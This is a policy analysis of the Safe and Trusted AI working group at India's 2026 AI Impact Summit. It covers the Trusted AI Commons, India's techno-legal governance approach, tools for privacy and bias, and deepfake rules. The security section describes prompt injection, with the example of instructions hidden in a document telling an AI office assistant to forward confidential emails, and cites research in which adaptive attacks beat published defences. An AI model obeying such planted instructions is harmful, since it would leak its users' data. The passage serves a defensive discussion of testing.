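# The Safe and Trusted AI working group of the India AI Impact Summit: mandate and themes

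## The working group: its mandate, leaders and documents

The India AI Impact Summit was an international meeting on artificial intelligence that the Indian government held in New Delhi in February 2026. It was the fourth in a series, after Bletchley Park in Britain (November 2023), Seoul (May 2024) and Paris (February 2025), and the first hosted by a developing country. *For People, Planet, and Progress* (Singh, Bharadwaj and colleagues, 2026), an essay collection from the think tank Carnegie India, reports that delegations from more than 100 countries and twenty-two heads of state or government attended. The Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology (MeitY) organised the summit under three "sutras", a Sanskrit word for guiding principles: People, Planet and Progress. Under the sutras were seven themes, called chakras: safe and trusted AI, skills and jobs, the inclusion of neglected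 groups, resilient systems that use less energy, scientific research, wider access to data and computing power, and the use of AI for economic growth and social good. Each theme had an international working group, also called a chakra, to prepare its documents. According to the Carnegie Endowment, India chaired all seven groups alongside co-chairs from abroad.

"Safe and Trusted AI" is the name of both the international working group and a pillar of the IndiaAI Mission, the national AI programme under MeitY. The pillar is a domestic funding programme that aims, in the OECD's words, to develop "adequate guardrails" for responsible AI. Official publicity has conflated the two. The Press Information Bureau's *Seven Chakras of the India–AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026), a government background paper from the week before the summit, gives the working group's purpose in a sentence. Under the same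 heading, it then lists Indian undertakings that the international group did not produce: thirteen projects selected under the pillar and the AI Safety Institute that India is setting up under it.

### The mandate

The organisers set out the group's task in four paragraphs headed "Technology-Led Governance for All", which form part of the AI Impact Summit's *About the Summit*. The passage begins with a claim about method. Governments have mostly tried to control AI through policy instruments and compliance checks, and the organisers hold that effective governance also needs technical means that match the sophistication and scale of the systems. They then name the means that they consider too scarce:

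- machine unlearning, which removes the influence of particular data from a model that has already trained on them;
- privacy-enhancing technologies, which let an organisation learn from personal data without exposing the people in them;
- algorithmic auditing systems, which examine how a system behaves against stated criteria;
- automated bias detection, which looks for differences in a system's results between groups of people;
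- pre-deployment safety testing, which probes a system for dangerous or unreliable behaviour before the public can use it;
- algorithmic transparency technologies, which help outsiders see how a system arrives at its results;
- automated compliance monitoring, which checks a running system against the rules that apply to it.

The organisers say the shortage is worst in the Global South, where regulators may have little capacity and also lack the tools. Their main warning is that, if nothing changes, the world will have two tiers of governance, and effective oversight will become "a privilege of technologically advanced regions". They add that countries lack interoperable ways of governing and assuring AI systems, so one country may not recognise another's tests or certificates. They propose giving every country access to the tools, "rather than relying solely on regulatory instruments that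 may stifle innovation".

The passage gives no figures or cases to support these claims. The OECD also said that tools are hard to come by, observing at a session during the summit that many tools for assessing AI are proprietary or require considerable technical expertise. The claim that having tools leads to oversight is harder to accept. *Prioritizing AI Assurance and Civil Society Engagement Following India’s AI Impact Summit*, a response from Partnership on AI, a non-profit that works on responsible AI, lists other obstacles in developing economies: too few people with the mix of skills that testing requires, too little time and infrastructure, gaps in regulation, and AI developers with little incentive to open their models and documentation to outside examiners. A free bias-detection program does little for a ministry whose supplier will not let it query the model, or which has nobody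 to interpret the results. When a test finds a fault, it usually takes a contract or a law to make the supplier repair it. The word "solely" leaves room for such laws, but the working group's mandate covers only the tools.

### Leaders, members and the Chennai meeting

The group's chair was Balaraman Ravindran, a computer scientist who heads the Department of Data Science and AI at the Indian Institute of Technology Madras (IIT Madras) in Chennai. He had also led the committee that drafted India's AI Governance Guidelines, published shortly before the summit. The co-chairs were Yoichi Iida of Japan and a Brazilian diplomat whom Ravindran calls Ambassador Garcia.

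Nidhi Singh interviewed Ravindran about the group's work in *Did India's AI Summit Get Safety Right?* (Singh and Ravindran, 2026), a podcast that Carnegie India published in June 2026. Ravindran recalled that the three leaders were "in sync from day one". He said they argued about mechanisms and wording but never about what the group should deliver, and they agreed that regulation should not stifle the wider adoption of AI. This is the chair's own, favourable account, but it helps explain the outcome, since three leaders who started from that premise were unlikely to propose binding rules.

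Ravindran interrupted Singh to correct her, pointing out that the working group included no companies, only country representatives and international organisations. The number of countries that took part is less clear. Mohammed Y. Safirulla, a MeitY official, said in a 2025 IIT Madras press release that each of the seven groups brought together experts from 112 countries and international organisations. According to the government's background paper of February 2026, over 100 countries engaged through the seven groups combined, so the figure of 112 probably covers all seven.

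The group's main public event before the summit was a two-day meeting at IIT Madras on 10 and 11 December 2025. The first evening was an inauguration, and the second day had public sessions and a closed meeting of the working group, which some members joined by video. The Press Information Bureau's *IIT Madras and IndiaAI Mission to Host Global Conclave* (2025) said the purpose was to turn principles of AI safety and governance into practice. The programme, *Conclave on Safe and Trusted AI* (2025), from the institute's Centre for Responsible AI (CeRAI), listed two questions for participants. The first was whether countries needed and wanted an open repository of safety resources with a focus on the Global South. The second was which models and roadmaps would let governments there apply AI governance principles in their own conditions. The first question led to the Trusted AI Commons, then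 still called the "AI Safety Commons", and the second led to the guidance note.

In the morning, a public panel discussed the repository in the auditorium while about twenty people met behind closed doors on governance guidelines. After lunch, the public panel covered the guidelines and the closed meeting covered the repository. The programme lists staff of Microsoft, Anthropic, Infosys and Wipro for the public panels, along with the head of the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI developers, but it marks both line-ups as still to be decided. It does not name the people in the closed meetings. The morning keynote speaker was Peter Mattson, the president of MLCommons, a body that AI companies fund to maintain shared tests for AI systems. None of this contradicts Ravindran, since companies could speak to the group in public without belonging to it. He told Singh that Google,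 OpenAI, Anthropic and NVIDIA all supported the idea of the Commons when the group suggested it.

The rule admitting only states and international organisations also excludes civil society. Partnership on AI wrote in the week of the summit that civil society needs a seat "at the table where official outcomes" take shape, not just a place on discussion panels. Its criticism was of the summit as a whole, but it also fits the Chennai programme, where Jhalak Kakkar of the Centre for Communication Governance in Delhi and Urvashi Aneja of the research group DFL were on the public afternoon panel but not in the closed session.

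Civil society groups took part in the run-up to the summit. The Global Network Initiative, an alliance that includes companies and rights organisations, held seven events with partners beforehand and supported 52 civil society leaders, most of them from Africa, Asia and Latin America, so that they could attend. Earlier summits had not included civil society more fully. CCG Delhi, the centre where Kakkar works, describes its part at Bletchley as limited and its influence at Paris as variable. Ravindran maintains that the guidance note took in a good deal of advice from stakeholders in the Global South, but Partnership on AI objected that drafters remain free to ignore advice. The Global South Research Network for Trustworthy AI, which Ravindran helped to form alongside the official process, gives civil society groups more room. It brings them together with research institutes, and it launched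 at the summit with the IndiaAI Mission's approval but has no government backing.

### The Trusted AI Commons

The working group produced the "Framework for the Trusted AI Commons" and the "Guidance Note on AI Governance", two of the twelve entries in *Key Outcomes*, IndiaAI's official list of the summit's results.

The Commons is a plan for a voluntary shared repository. Varsha Radhakrishnan of CPPR, a public policy research centre in Kochi, describes its framework, which starts from a diagnosis close to the mandate's, that countries broadly agree on the principles of responsible AI but have difficulty putting them into practice because of "limited mechanisms for implementation" and uneven access to resources, technical support and institutional capacity. The Commons would gather evaluation tools, benchmarks (standard sets of questions or tasks for measuring a system), methods for reducing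 bias, auditing instruments, and frameworks for red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a system misbehave. Anyone could use the collection, though it is designed mainly for countries with few resources. It is also modular, so a country could take the parts it wants and fit them into its own rules without having to bring those rules into line with anyone else's.

India hosts a small secretariat for the Commons, an informal steering group meets twice a year, and the contributors are volunteers. Joining creates no compliance duties and no liability. Radhakrishnan counts 22 countries and the UN children's fund UNICEF as endorsers in February 2026, among them Brazil, Canada, France, Japan, Nigeria, Singapore and the United Kingdom, and notes that the United States was not one of them. In the New Delhi Declaration, the summit's non-binding joint statement, 90 countries, the European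 Union and the UN agricultural fund IFAD "recognize" the development of the Commons and its guidance note. The text published by India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026) lists the United States, China and Russia among them. Governments were evidently more willing to recognise the Commons in a general statement than to endorse it directly. Nigeria, however, endorsed the Commons but is not listed under the Declaration.

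Funding is the Commons' weak point. Ravindran, the chair of the group that designed it, told Singh that it did not receive enough budgetary commitments to do its own development work. For now, it can collect and publicise what other people have made. The hope is that once users see its value, funders will pay for research on the gaps it exposes. In June 2026, four months after the summit, the Commons had not yet opened. Ravindran said that his colleagues had begun to gather material and that an announcement would come soon. He added that it would be hosted in India, "as I understand it".

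Some of the material was to come through the OECD, which already runs a public catalogue of tools and metrics for trustworthy AI. On 17 February, at a summit session with Mozilla, the French developer Mistral AI, the UK AI Security Institute and others, the OECD opened a call for open-source tools that assess or monitor the safety, security and trustworthiness of AI systems. Submissions closed on 31 March. Selected tools would go into both the OECD's catalogue and the "upcoming" Commons, and the OECD has agreed to direct its users to material in the Commons.

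Ravindran says the second catalogue adds a focus on the Global South, where people lack both an understanding of what safety means in local conditions and the datasets and benchmarks to test for it. That is a fair answer, but it makes the lack of funding matter more. A catalogue can cheaply list general-purpose tools that already exist, but a test of medical advice in a language with little written material online often does not exist, and somebody has to pay to make it.

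Upkeep will cost money too. The summit's working group on economic growth and social good produced another repository with a confusingly similar name, the Global AI Impact Commons, which collects examples of AI projects that have worked. Singh and colleagues warn that it will decay into an unreliable archive without continuous curation, a permanent institution behind it and stable funding. The warning applies at least as strongly to a collection of safety tests, which goes stale faster. A benchmark loses its value once its questions leak into the training data of the models it is meant to measure.

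### The guidance note

The group's second document is for officials who draft national AI policy. It identifies the issues that such a policy should address and leaves each country to decide how. Ravindran says it is neither a framework nor a policy document, and that a government could not simply implement it as written.

Many of those issues concern "enablement", which Ravindran insists deserves as much attention as regulation in the Global South, so the note also covers capacity building and the supply of computing power. Its first draft borrowed principles from India's AI Governance Guidelines. The members then reworked it over several rounds, moving from general principles to specific issues. The note also includes parts of the institutional structure that the guidelines propose for India. Ravindran suggests reading the guidelines as one example of how a country might turn the note into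 a national version, but the guidelines came first and were the note's starting point. Drafters elsewhere who want to see the note applied would therefore benefit from a second example, from a country that did not write the original text.

Ravindran gives two reasons for prescribing nothing. The first is political: had the note been prescriptive, "almost none of the countries that supported it would have done so". The second is that laws, cultures and concerns differ too much between countries for a universal policy to work. Only the first is plainly true. The differences do rule out a single detailed policy for everyone, but countries with very different legal systems adopt common minimum rules in other fields, such as aviation safety. The group could have chosen something between a detailed policy and a list of topics, and the political reason explains why it did not.

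He also claims that nobody had really produced a guiding document of this kind before. The summit's mandate page lists several earlier multilateral texts, including the G20 AI Principles, the African Declaration on AI and the Hamburg Declaration on Responsible AI. If the note is new, it is new in its form, a list of issues for people who draft policy, and in how much of it came from developing countries.

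Singh says 22 countries endorsed the note, and Radhakrishnan gives the same number for the Commons. A single list of endorsers for both documents would explain the match, and the Declaration treats the note as belonging to the Commons. But neither Singh nor Radhakrishnan says the lists are the same, and the seven countries Radhakrishnan names are endorsers of the Commons.

### A health ministry's chatbot

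A hypothetical case illustrates the scope of the two documents. Nigeria's health ministry wants to offer a chatbot that answers questions in Hausa about malaria and runs on a foreign company's model.

Once the Commons opens, the ministry's staff could search it before they launch. They might find a red-teaming protocol for medical chatbots, a method for checking whether answers are worse in Hausa than in English, and an account of how another ministry with little data ran its trial. These would be free and could save the staff months of work. But if nobody has written a set of malaria questions in Hausa with correct answers, the search would only show that it is missing. The ministry would then have to find nurses and Hausa speakers to write the questions and grade the replies, or wait for someone else to do it. Ravindran mentions that MLCommons is working on tests for under-represented languages.

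Suppose also that the staff build their test and the chatbot answers 85 of 100 questions correctly. The Commons has no pass mark they could use to decide whether to go ahead. It does not require the company to open its model for inspection or correct the other 15 answers, and it does not settle who is responsible if a patient follows a wrong answer.

The guidance note would go to a different audience, the officials who are writing Nigeria's AI policy. It would prompt them to ask who will train people to carry out such tests and where the computing power will come from. If they also follow the Indian model, they will consider a channel for clinics to report failures. They would have to decide for themselves whether a chatbot may recommend a dose, which agency should receive the reports and whether reporting should be compulsory.

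## The techno-legal approach, and its tools for privacy, bias and security

India has already settled some of the questions that the guidance note leaves to other governments. It prefers the techno-legal approach, in which engineers build a legal duty into an AI system as a technical control, so that the software blocks or records a breach. Two Indian documents define this approach. MeitY released the first, *India AI Governance Guidelines* (Ravindran, Singh, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025), in November 2025, three months before the summit. The second, "Strengthening AI Governance Through Techno-Legal Framework", is a white paper from Ajay Kumar Sood, the government's Principal Scientific Adviser. The working group issued neither document, although its chair led the committee that drafted the guidelines.

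### The guidelines and the white paper

The committee adapted its seven principles from a report on AI in finance for the Reserve Bank of India, the central bank. They are trust; people first; innovation over restraint; fairness and equity; accountability; systems people can understand; and safety, resilience and sustainability. "Innovation over restraint" has the clearest consequences for policy. Other things being equal, the committee prefers responsible innovation to caution, and it advises regulators to avoid licences and mandatory approvals unless necessary.

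The committee also saw no need for a separate AI law at that stage, because existing laws cover many of the risks. For example, the criminal code and the Information Technology Act of 2000 apply to someone who impersonates another person with a deepfake, and the Digital Personal Data Protection Act applies to a developer who trains a model on personal data without consent. But the committee found gaps, including one in the law that restricts prenatal testing to prevent sex selection. It wants that law reviewed because an AI model that reads medical scans could reveal the sex of a foetus.

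It recommended creating two bodies and expanding the role of the AI Safety Institute. An AI Governance Group of ministries, regulators and government advisers would coordinate policy, with advice from a Technology and Policy Expert Committee. The institute would test systems, draft standards and promote safety tools. Each sector's regulators would still handle enforcement. In April 2026 the government set up the group as the AI Governance and Economic Group, with the expert committee to support it, according to Nadkarni in *Notes from the Asia-Pacific region*, a column for the privacy association IAPP.

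The Office of the Principal Scientific Adviser released the white paper on 23 January 2026. Officials describe it as an explanatory document, as IANS's *Centre releases white paper on strengthening AI governance* notes, so it creates no obligations. Ravindran had helped prepare for it by co-moderating a roundtable on the subject, where speakers discussed the trade-off between privacy and performance, according to Free Press Journal's *'India Ready To Adopt Techno-Legal Approach To AI Governance'*.

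The white paper extends the approach to a system's whole life, with controls at five stages, starting with the collection and protection of data, according to the law firm AMLEGALS's summary, *Top 14 Insights from "Techno Legal Whitepaper on Strengthening AI Governance"*. The controls described in DSCI's *Summary of Office of PSA's Whitepaper on Strengthening AI Governance* (2026) include privacy-enhancing technologies and "AI firewalls", which are filters that inspect a model's inputs and outputs. To keep costs down, companies would connect their systems to India's digital public infrastructure, the shared national systems for identity, payments and documents.

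### What sets the approach apart

Suppose a bank wants to train a lending model on its customers' records, and the law requires their consent. A standalone AI law might add a new duty, such as a licence for lending models. Under self-regulation, the bank would publish a promise to ask its customers. In an ordinary compliance check, an auditor would later sample the files and look for consent forms. Under a techno-legal control, the training software checks each record for a digital consent token before using it and rejects any record without one. This prevents the breach if the bank uses the software and the customers understood what they agreed to.

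India already uses consent tokens of this kind in finance, through the Data Empowerment and Protection Architecture (DEPA). The think tank iSPIRT, whose co-founder Sharad Sharma sat on the drafting committee, promotes a version for AI called "DEPA for AI Training". According to iSPIRT's *DEPA is India's structural response to AI's prevailing political economy*, a hospital or bank keeps its data and the developer brings the model to the data. Training takes place in a "confidential clean room", a sealed computing environment, under a contract that software can enforce, and the system keeps records for auditors.

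In practice the approach overlaps with self-regulation. The committee asks companies only to "explore" techno-legal solutions, and it lists these solutions among the ways to hold firms to voluntary commitments. A company breaks no rule by leaving them out. Tech Policy Press' *India's New AI Governance Plan Is Much Ado About Nothing* calls the guidelines a hands-off approach that turns quickly to self-regulation. That fairly describes what companies had to do in November 2025, although existing law still bound them.

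### Privacy: noise and forgetting

Differential privacy limits what anyone can learn about one person from a trained model. During training, the software caps the influence of each record and adds random noise. A number called epsilon (ε) sets the strength of the protection. If two datasets are identical except that one includes a certain patient's record, the basic version guarantees that any given result of training is at most e^ε times as likely with one dataset as with the other. At ε = 0.1 that factor is about 1.105, so including the patient can make a result at most about 10.5% more likely. At ε = 2 the factor is about 7.4, so the protection is much weaker.

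iSPIRT's *FAQs and Facts on Techno-Legal Regulation* puts the benefit too strongly, with the claim that privacy budgets "will prevent individual contributions from being traced". The method sets a bound, and the bound covers one record. If forty documents mention the same patient and ε is 0.1 for each document, the factor for that patient can reach e⁴, or about 55. Someone has to choose ε and decide whether it should protect a document or a person, and a law that simply demands privacy settles neither.

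Stronger protection needs more noise, which makes the model less accurate. The committee acknowledges that privacy-enhancing technologies can reduce performance on some benchmarks. VaultGemma, a language model Google trained with differential privacy in 2025, performed about as well as ordinary models from five years earlier. A hospital might accept lower accuracy in a program that sorts appointment letters but not in one that reads scans.

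Machine unlearning is meant to remove the influence of a person's data from a trained model when that person withdraws consent. Deleting the record from a database is not enough, because the record has already influenced the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Retraining the model without the record is the surest remedy, but it is very expensive for a large model. Developers therefore use approximate methods, which adjust the existing weights until the model stops reproducing the material.

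Unlearning may leave the unwanted material in the model. In *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) took models that had been through unlearning and stored their weights at lower precision, a routine way to make a model cheaper to run. When the unlearning method also tried to preserve the model's general abilities, the models kept an average of 21% of the unwanted knowledge before this step and 83% after it. An inspector who tested only the original version could therefore have certified a deletion that did not hold in the lower-precision version.

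### Bias: what a ratio can and cannot settle

Sood argued at the summit that safeguards built in during development can help with algorithmic bias, according to Rediff's *AI Legal Safeguards*. The simplest example is automated bias testing. Suppose a lending model approves 60% of applicants from one group and 42% from another. A testing tool divides 42 by 60 and gets 0.70. Under a rule of thumb that US agencies adopted for hiring in 1978, a ratio below 0.80 is a sign of possible discrimination, so the model would fail the test.

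The calculation takes little enough computing to run every night, but the ratio is hard to interpret without the number of applicants. With 50 people in each group, the model approved 30 and 21. If the model treated both groups alike, a gap at least that large would occur by chance about 7% of the time. With 1,000 people in each group and the same approval rates, chance would no longer be a plausible explanation.

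The ratio also doesn't show what caused the gap. If 60 of every 100 applicants in the first group would repay a loan and 42 of every 100 in the second, a model that predicted repayment perfectly would produce these approval rates. A test that compared approval rates only among people who would repay would find no gap. Which test to use depends on what fairness requires, because the difference in repayment may itself come from lower wages or earlier exclusion from credit.

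Testing for bias also requires choosing which groups to compare. A lender that tests only by sex can pass while its model rejects one caste far more often than another. To test by caste, it has to record caste or guess it from surnames, which conflicts with the duty to collect as little personal data as possible. The white paper acknowledges this conflict between fairness and data minimisation and recommends that organisations document such decisions, according to Independent Directors Databank (2026). A written record helps a regulator who later disagrees with the decision, but the lender still has to work out how to resolve the conflict.

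There is also no mathematical reason to set the threshold at 0.80 rather than 0.75 or 0.90. The figure comes from an American rule of thumb for hiring, which does not determine what gap is lawful in Indian lending. The lender could reach 0.80 by raising approvals in the second group from 42% to 48%, or by cutting approvals in the first group from 60% to 52.5%. The tool would accept either change, though the cut would help nobody. A court, a regulator or a contract has to determine whether the bank or the model's supplier owes anything to the people the model has already turned down. The committee proposed "graded" liability, based on a company's function, the level of risk and the care it took, but left the details to later work.

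iSPIRT's volunteers suggest moving the check to an earlier point. When a dataset enters the clean room, software would compare its mix of people with a regulator's baseline and trigger "appropriate remedial measures" if it found a bias. They say that regulators and courts have already defined the requirements, but they cite no such baseline. The check would also miss a common problem. Half the records in a dataset may belong to women, and the loan decisions in those records may still be unfair to them.

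In one project under the domestic Safe and Trusted AI pillar, the research group DFL and the data company Karya are evaluating gender bias in the answers of language models for agriculture. A test of this kind might ask a model the same question about a tractor loan twice, once as a man and once as a woman, and compare the advice. This is easy to do in Hindi, where many verb forms show the speaker's gender. A model can therefore pick up the speaker's gender from an ordinary question, which is easy to overlook. The test can reveal that women get worse advice, but someone who knows farming has to judge whether the advice is any good.

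### Security: testing by attack

Under the same domestic pillar, the company Globals ITES and the Indian Institute of Information Technology in Dharwad are developing Anvil, a penetration-testing tool for language models and other generative AI. Penetration testers attack a system with its owner's permission to find weaknesses before a criminal does. One common attack on generative AI is prompt injection, in which the attacker hides instructions in a web page or document that the model will read, for instance telling an AI office assistant to forward confidential emails.

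Automation lets a small team try far more attacks than it could by hand, but even if every test attack fails, others could still succeed. If 300 randomly chosen attacks all fail, the tester can be about 95% confident that fewer than 1% of attacks of that kind would succeed. A service that faces 100,000 such attacks a day could still let through almost 1,000.

Real attackers also do not choose at random. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tailored attacks to each of twelve published defences and beat most of them more than 90% of the time, although the developers of most had reported almost no successful attacks. Some of the defences were filters of the same general type as the white paper's AI firewalls. Certifying a system against a fixed library of attacks would therefore be misleading. The tool is more useful for finding faults, as long as the owner repairs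 them and testers then try new attacks.

### The argument for building governance in

The case for the techno-legal approach comes down to three steps:

1. AI changes faster than legislators can write statutes.
2. Controls inside AI systems work at the same scale as the systems.
3. Governance should therefore be part of the systems' design.

India's experience in 2026 supports the claim about speed. Aryan's *Govt body plans legal framework for AI companies* (2026) reported that in April the new governance group was preparing to argue for a single legal framework for AI companies. In July S. Krishnan, the top civil servant at MeitY, said that the time had "probably" come for separate legislation, according to The Pioneer's *Time has come for separate AI law, says IT Secretary* (2026). On 8 October the minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, promised to publish a consultation paper within a month. Hindustan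 Times' *MeitY cites developments in advanced AI models as consultation paper delayed* (2026) reported on 6 December that the paper, which would come before a draft law, was late, and that MeitY attributed the delay to advances in AI.

But a law can cover a technology without describing it. According to Nadkarni, a junior minister told Parliament in the summer of 2026 that the Information Technology Act, which is a quarter of a century old, applies to AI because it is technology-neutral. Leaving the Act unchanged does create uncertainty, however. Its definition of an "intermediary", a service that handles other people's data, includes search engines and even cyber cafes, but the committee found it unclear how the term applies to a system that writes its own content. Technical controls become outdated too, as the research on unlearning and prompt injection showed. The speed at which AI changes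 is a good reason to keep detailed technical requirements out of statutes, where they are slow to change, but a weaker reason to do without a statute.

iSPIRT's volunteers go further. Where people know how a system can fail, they would have law do 80% of the work and technology 20%. Where the failures are unknown, as in AI, they would reverse the proportions and improve the controls as new failures come to light. They give no derivation for the figures. The difficulty is that a control can only check for a failure that somebody has thought of, so it offers least protection against the unknown ones. People outside the system often notice those first. The committee's proposal for a national database of AI incidents, to which companies and individuals could report harm, would give them somewhere to take what they find.

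The claim about scale is stronger. iSPIRT's volunteers point out that India does not have the thousands of judges or the "armies of auditors" it would need to police AI for 1.4 billion people. Software can check consent tokens billions of times at little cost because each token is either valid or not. Unfair lending has no such test, and a badly chosen threshold would repeat the same mistake in every bank branch.

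The controls also work only if someone installs them. A developer who trains a model abroad on scraped data does not use an Indian clean room. In India, smaller firms and public agencies often lack the skills and tools to audit or monitor AI, a weakness the white paper identifies, according to DT Next's *Flagging governance risks*.

In January 2025, Rahul Matthan, a lawyer who also sat on the drafting committee, questioned whether technology could establish who is liable when AI causes harm. iSPIRT's answer is a proposed "AI Chain", a tamper-evident log that would record the user, the model version, the operator and the time of each operation, but not the prompt or the answer. The log could settle a dispute over which company's model a clinic used, but a court would have to look elsewhere for evidence that the model's answer was negligent. iSPIRT's volunteers also concede that people in power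 could use tracking data for surveillance if they got around the access controls.

The conclusion therefore holds only for rules that a machine can check, in systems whose owners have to use the control. The drafting committee takes a similar position, recommending techno-legal measures where the regulatory aim is clear and many people would benefit. It says that measures someone has already tested tend to work best. It adds that DEPA for AI Training does little about a model's effects after training, and calls for audits, rules for sensitive sectors and institutional oversight alongside it. iSPIRT, by contrast, calls techno-legal regulation the only practicable way to regulate AI effectively at scale.

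Partnership on AI objects that narrow tools do not replace institutions. The lending example supports this, because every question the ratio left open needs a body with the authority to answer it. Ravindran told Singh that the guidelines, despite their reputation, are only partly techno-legal because the technology is not ready. That meets the objection for now, but it implies that better technology would allow a more fully techno-legal version. Better technology would fix unlearning that leaves data behind, but institutions would still have to decide which castes a bank must compare and who compensates a rejected applicant.

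Vaishnaw's position now combines technical measures and legislation. On 8 October he said that legislation alone could not govern AI and called for a "techno-legal solution", with industry taking primary responsibility for the risks, according to IANS's *Govt coming out with paper on AI regulations next month* (2026). EconoTimes' *India Plans Public Consultation on AI Law in Coming Weeks* (2026) reported that two weeks later he said the risks now warranted a law. The guidelines did not make the controls compulsory. A law could do so for some of them, but he had not said whether it would.

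### What the working group took from the guidelines

The working group drew on both halves of the Indian approach, putting the principles and institutions in the guidance note and the technical tools in the Trusted AI Commons.

In India's definition of the techno-legal approach, a technical control enforces a duty that already exists in law, but neither of the working group's documents ties a tool to a legal duty. The group also did not adopt India's preference for existing law over a new AI act as a common position, so it was not committed to that preference when India began to reconsider it five months later.

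## Deepfakes, synthetic content and content provenance

Deepfakes are the area where India has made technical controls compulsory. On 20 February 2026, during the summit, India began requiring large platforms to check uploads for synthetic content and label what they find. MeitY imposed these duties by amending the IT Rules 2021, which regulate online services under the Information Technology Act. The duties are domestic law, and the working group did not write them.

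Neither the AI Impact Summit's mandate for the group nor the Ministry of External Affairs's text of the New Delhi Declaration names deepfakes or content provenance. CPPR's account of the Trusted AI Commons does not mention deepfake detectors, although "evaluation tools" could cover them. However, the *India AI Governance Guidelines*, the source of the guidance note's first draft, count deepfakes among the risks of AI. Detection was at first a priority of the Indian government's summit agenda, according to *Trust in What We See* by WITNESS, a human rights organisation that helps people use video as evidence.

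### Labels, watermarks, signed records and detectors

Suppose a fake video shows India's finance minister announcing that the banks will close. There are four main techniques for telling viewers that it is fake.

A visible label is a caption or icon stating that AI made a video. Viewers need no software to read it, but it shows only that somebody attached it. Whoever spreads a fake can crop the label out or never add one, so a missing label doesn't show that a video is real. When the publication Indicator made 516 test posts of AI-generated images and videos on several large platforms in 2025, the platforms correctly labelled only about 30% of them.

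An invisible watermark is a pattern that the AI generator hides in a video by changing the pixels very slightly, using a secret key. A detector with the key can read the pattern. Suppose the pattern holds 48 bits and the detector reports a match when at least 40 are correct. In a video without the watermark, each bit has an even chance of matching, so fewer than two in a million such videos would match by chance. A match is strong evidence that the video came from that generator, unless someone has copied the watermark onto real footage. A missing watermark is only weak evidence that a video is not AI-generated, because many generators add none and attackers can remove them. Kassis and Hengartner, in *UnMarker* (2025), attacked several image watermarks without access to the detectors, and even the detector for the most resistant scheme then recognised only 43% of that scheme's images.

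A signed provenance record works in the opposite direction, since it helps honest publishers show where their material came from:

1. A camera or editing program runs the file through a hash function, which turns it into a short string of characters. Changing one pixel produces a different string.
2. The program attaches a statement of how it made or edited the file, and signs the hash and the statement with a private key.
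3. The viewer's software calculates the hash again and checks the signature with the matching public key. If either check fails, someone has changed the file or the record since the signing.

The best-developed open standard is Content Credentials, from the industry coalition C2PA. It adds a signed entry for each edit, so viewers can follow a file's history. A valid record proves that the holder of the key signed this exact file, but not that the event happened, because a camera will also sign a photograph of a screen showing a deepfake. In 2025 Nikon revoked its signing certificates after a user got one of its cameras to sign an image that had no valid record of its own. More commonly, platforms discard the record or do not show it. When the Washington Post uploaded an AI-generated video with Content Credentials to eight platforms in October 2025, only one told users that the video was not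 real.

After-the-fact detection needs no help from whoever made the video. Engineers train a classifier on real and synthetic examples. The classifier then scores each new video, and the operator sets the score at which a video is flagged. The score is an estimate, and it is less reliable when the video comes from an unfamiliar generator or has been compressed by an app. *Deepfake-Eval-2024* (Chandra, Murtfeldt and colleagues, 2025) tested leading open-source detectors on deepfakes that had circulated online in 2024. Compared with older benchmarks, the standard measure of how well the detectors separate fake from real fell by 50% for video, 48% for audio and 45% for images. Commercial detectors did better, but not as well as human forensic analysts.

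### What automatic removal would do

Even a fairly good detector makes many mistakes when most of the material it checks is real. Suppose users upload 1,000,000 clips, of which 10,000 (1%) are synthetic, and a detector catches 90% of the synthetic clips but wrongly flags 5% of the real ones. It makes 9,000 correct flags and 49,500 false ones, so only about 15% of its flags are right.

A platform that automatically removed every flagged clip would take down eleven real clips for every two synthetic ones, and 1,000 synthetic clips would stay up. Some of the 9,000 correctly flagged clips would be lawful, such as an advertisement with a virtual presenter. Human reviewers could check the flags first, but at two minutes a clip they would need 1,950 hours, or about 244 eight-hour shifts. For 95% of the flags to be right, the detector would have to wrongly flag no more than about one real clip in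 2,100, instead of one in twenty.

The same detector is much more useful for clips that people have already reported. If 500 of 1,000 reported clips are synthetic, it flags 450 of them and 25 of the real clips, so about 95% of its flags are right. A detector good enough to help investigate complaints may therefore be far too unreliable to screen every upload.

### The amended IT Rules

MeitY published draft amendments on 22 October 2025 that dealt mainly with labels and metadata, according to the law firm JSA (2026). The draft covered all AI output and would have required a visible label over 10% of the content. In the final rules of 10 February 2026, MeitY dropped the 10% requirement and narrowed the scope to sound and images. In *India’s Synthetic Media Rules Build Enforcement on the Wrong Foundation*, WITNESS welcomes both changes but objects that MeitY also added duties, including filtering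 before publication, without consulting the public on them.

The rules apply to "synthetically generated information". *The Information Technology (Intermediary Guidelines and Digital Media Ethics Code) Amendment Rules*, a guide on the Indian government portal Vikaspedia, defines this as audio or visual material created or altered with a computer so that it appears real and shows a person or event in a way that people are likely to take as genuine. This could include a convincing forgery made by hand in an image editor. It does not include AI-written text, as the law firm Freshfields notes in *India targets deepfakes and AI generated content*, so a fabricated news article needs no label.

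MeitY's FAQ *IT Act & Rules* lists further exclusions: routine edits such as cropping and noise reduction, blurring to protect privacy, translations and subtitles, and teaching material that uses hypothetical examples.

Services that let people make or share synthetic content must use technical measures to prevent unlawful material, such as child sexual abuse imagery, non-consensual intimate images, deceptive impersonations, forged documents and depictions of fabricated events. They must clearly label the synthetic content they allow and, as far as technically feasible, embed permanent metadata with a unique identifier. They may not offer users a way to remove the label or the metadata.

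Large social media platforms must also ask users whether each upload is synthetic, check the answer by technical means before publication, and label any content found to be synthetic. Detectors produce the most false flags in this kind of screening. A real clip flagged by mistake would normally be mislabeled rather than removed, but labeling genuine footage of police violence as synthetic could do serious harm.

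MeitY also shortened the deadlines for acting on notices and complaints, including those about content that has nothing to do with AI:

| What the platform receives | Old deadline | New deadline |
|---|---|---|
| A court order or reasoned government notice to remove unlawful content | 36 hours | 3 hours |
| A complaint about nudity, sexual content, impersonation or morphed images | 24 hours | 2 hours |
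| Certain other requests to remove prohibited content | 72 hours | 36 hours |
| Any other user complaint | 15 days | 7 days |

The metadata duty is weaker than it looks, because the identifier shows which company's system handled the file but not what AI did to it. The rules also do not require a signature, so a viewer cannot tell whether someone has altered the metadata. A study for the European Commission (2026) separates unsigned metadata from signed records for a similar reason. WITNESS wants India to require an open standard such as Content Credentials. It has a stake in that proposal because it helps to lead C2PA, but its practical argument supports any shared standard, since platforms may be unable to read each other's metadata if each invents its own format.

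### The free-expression objection

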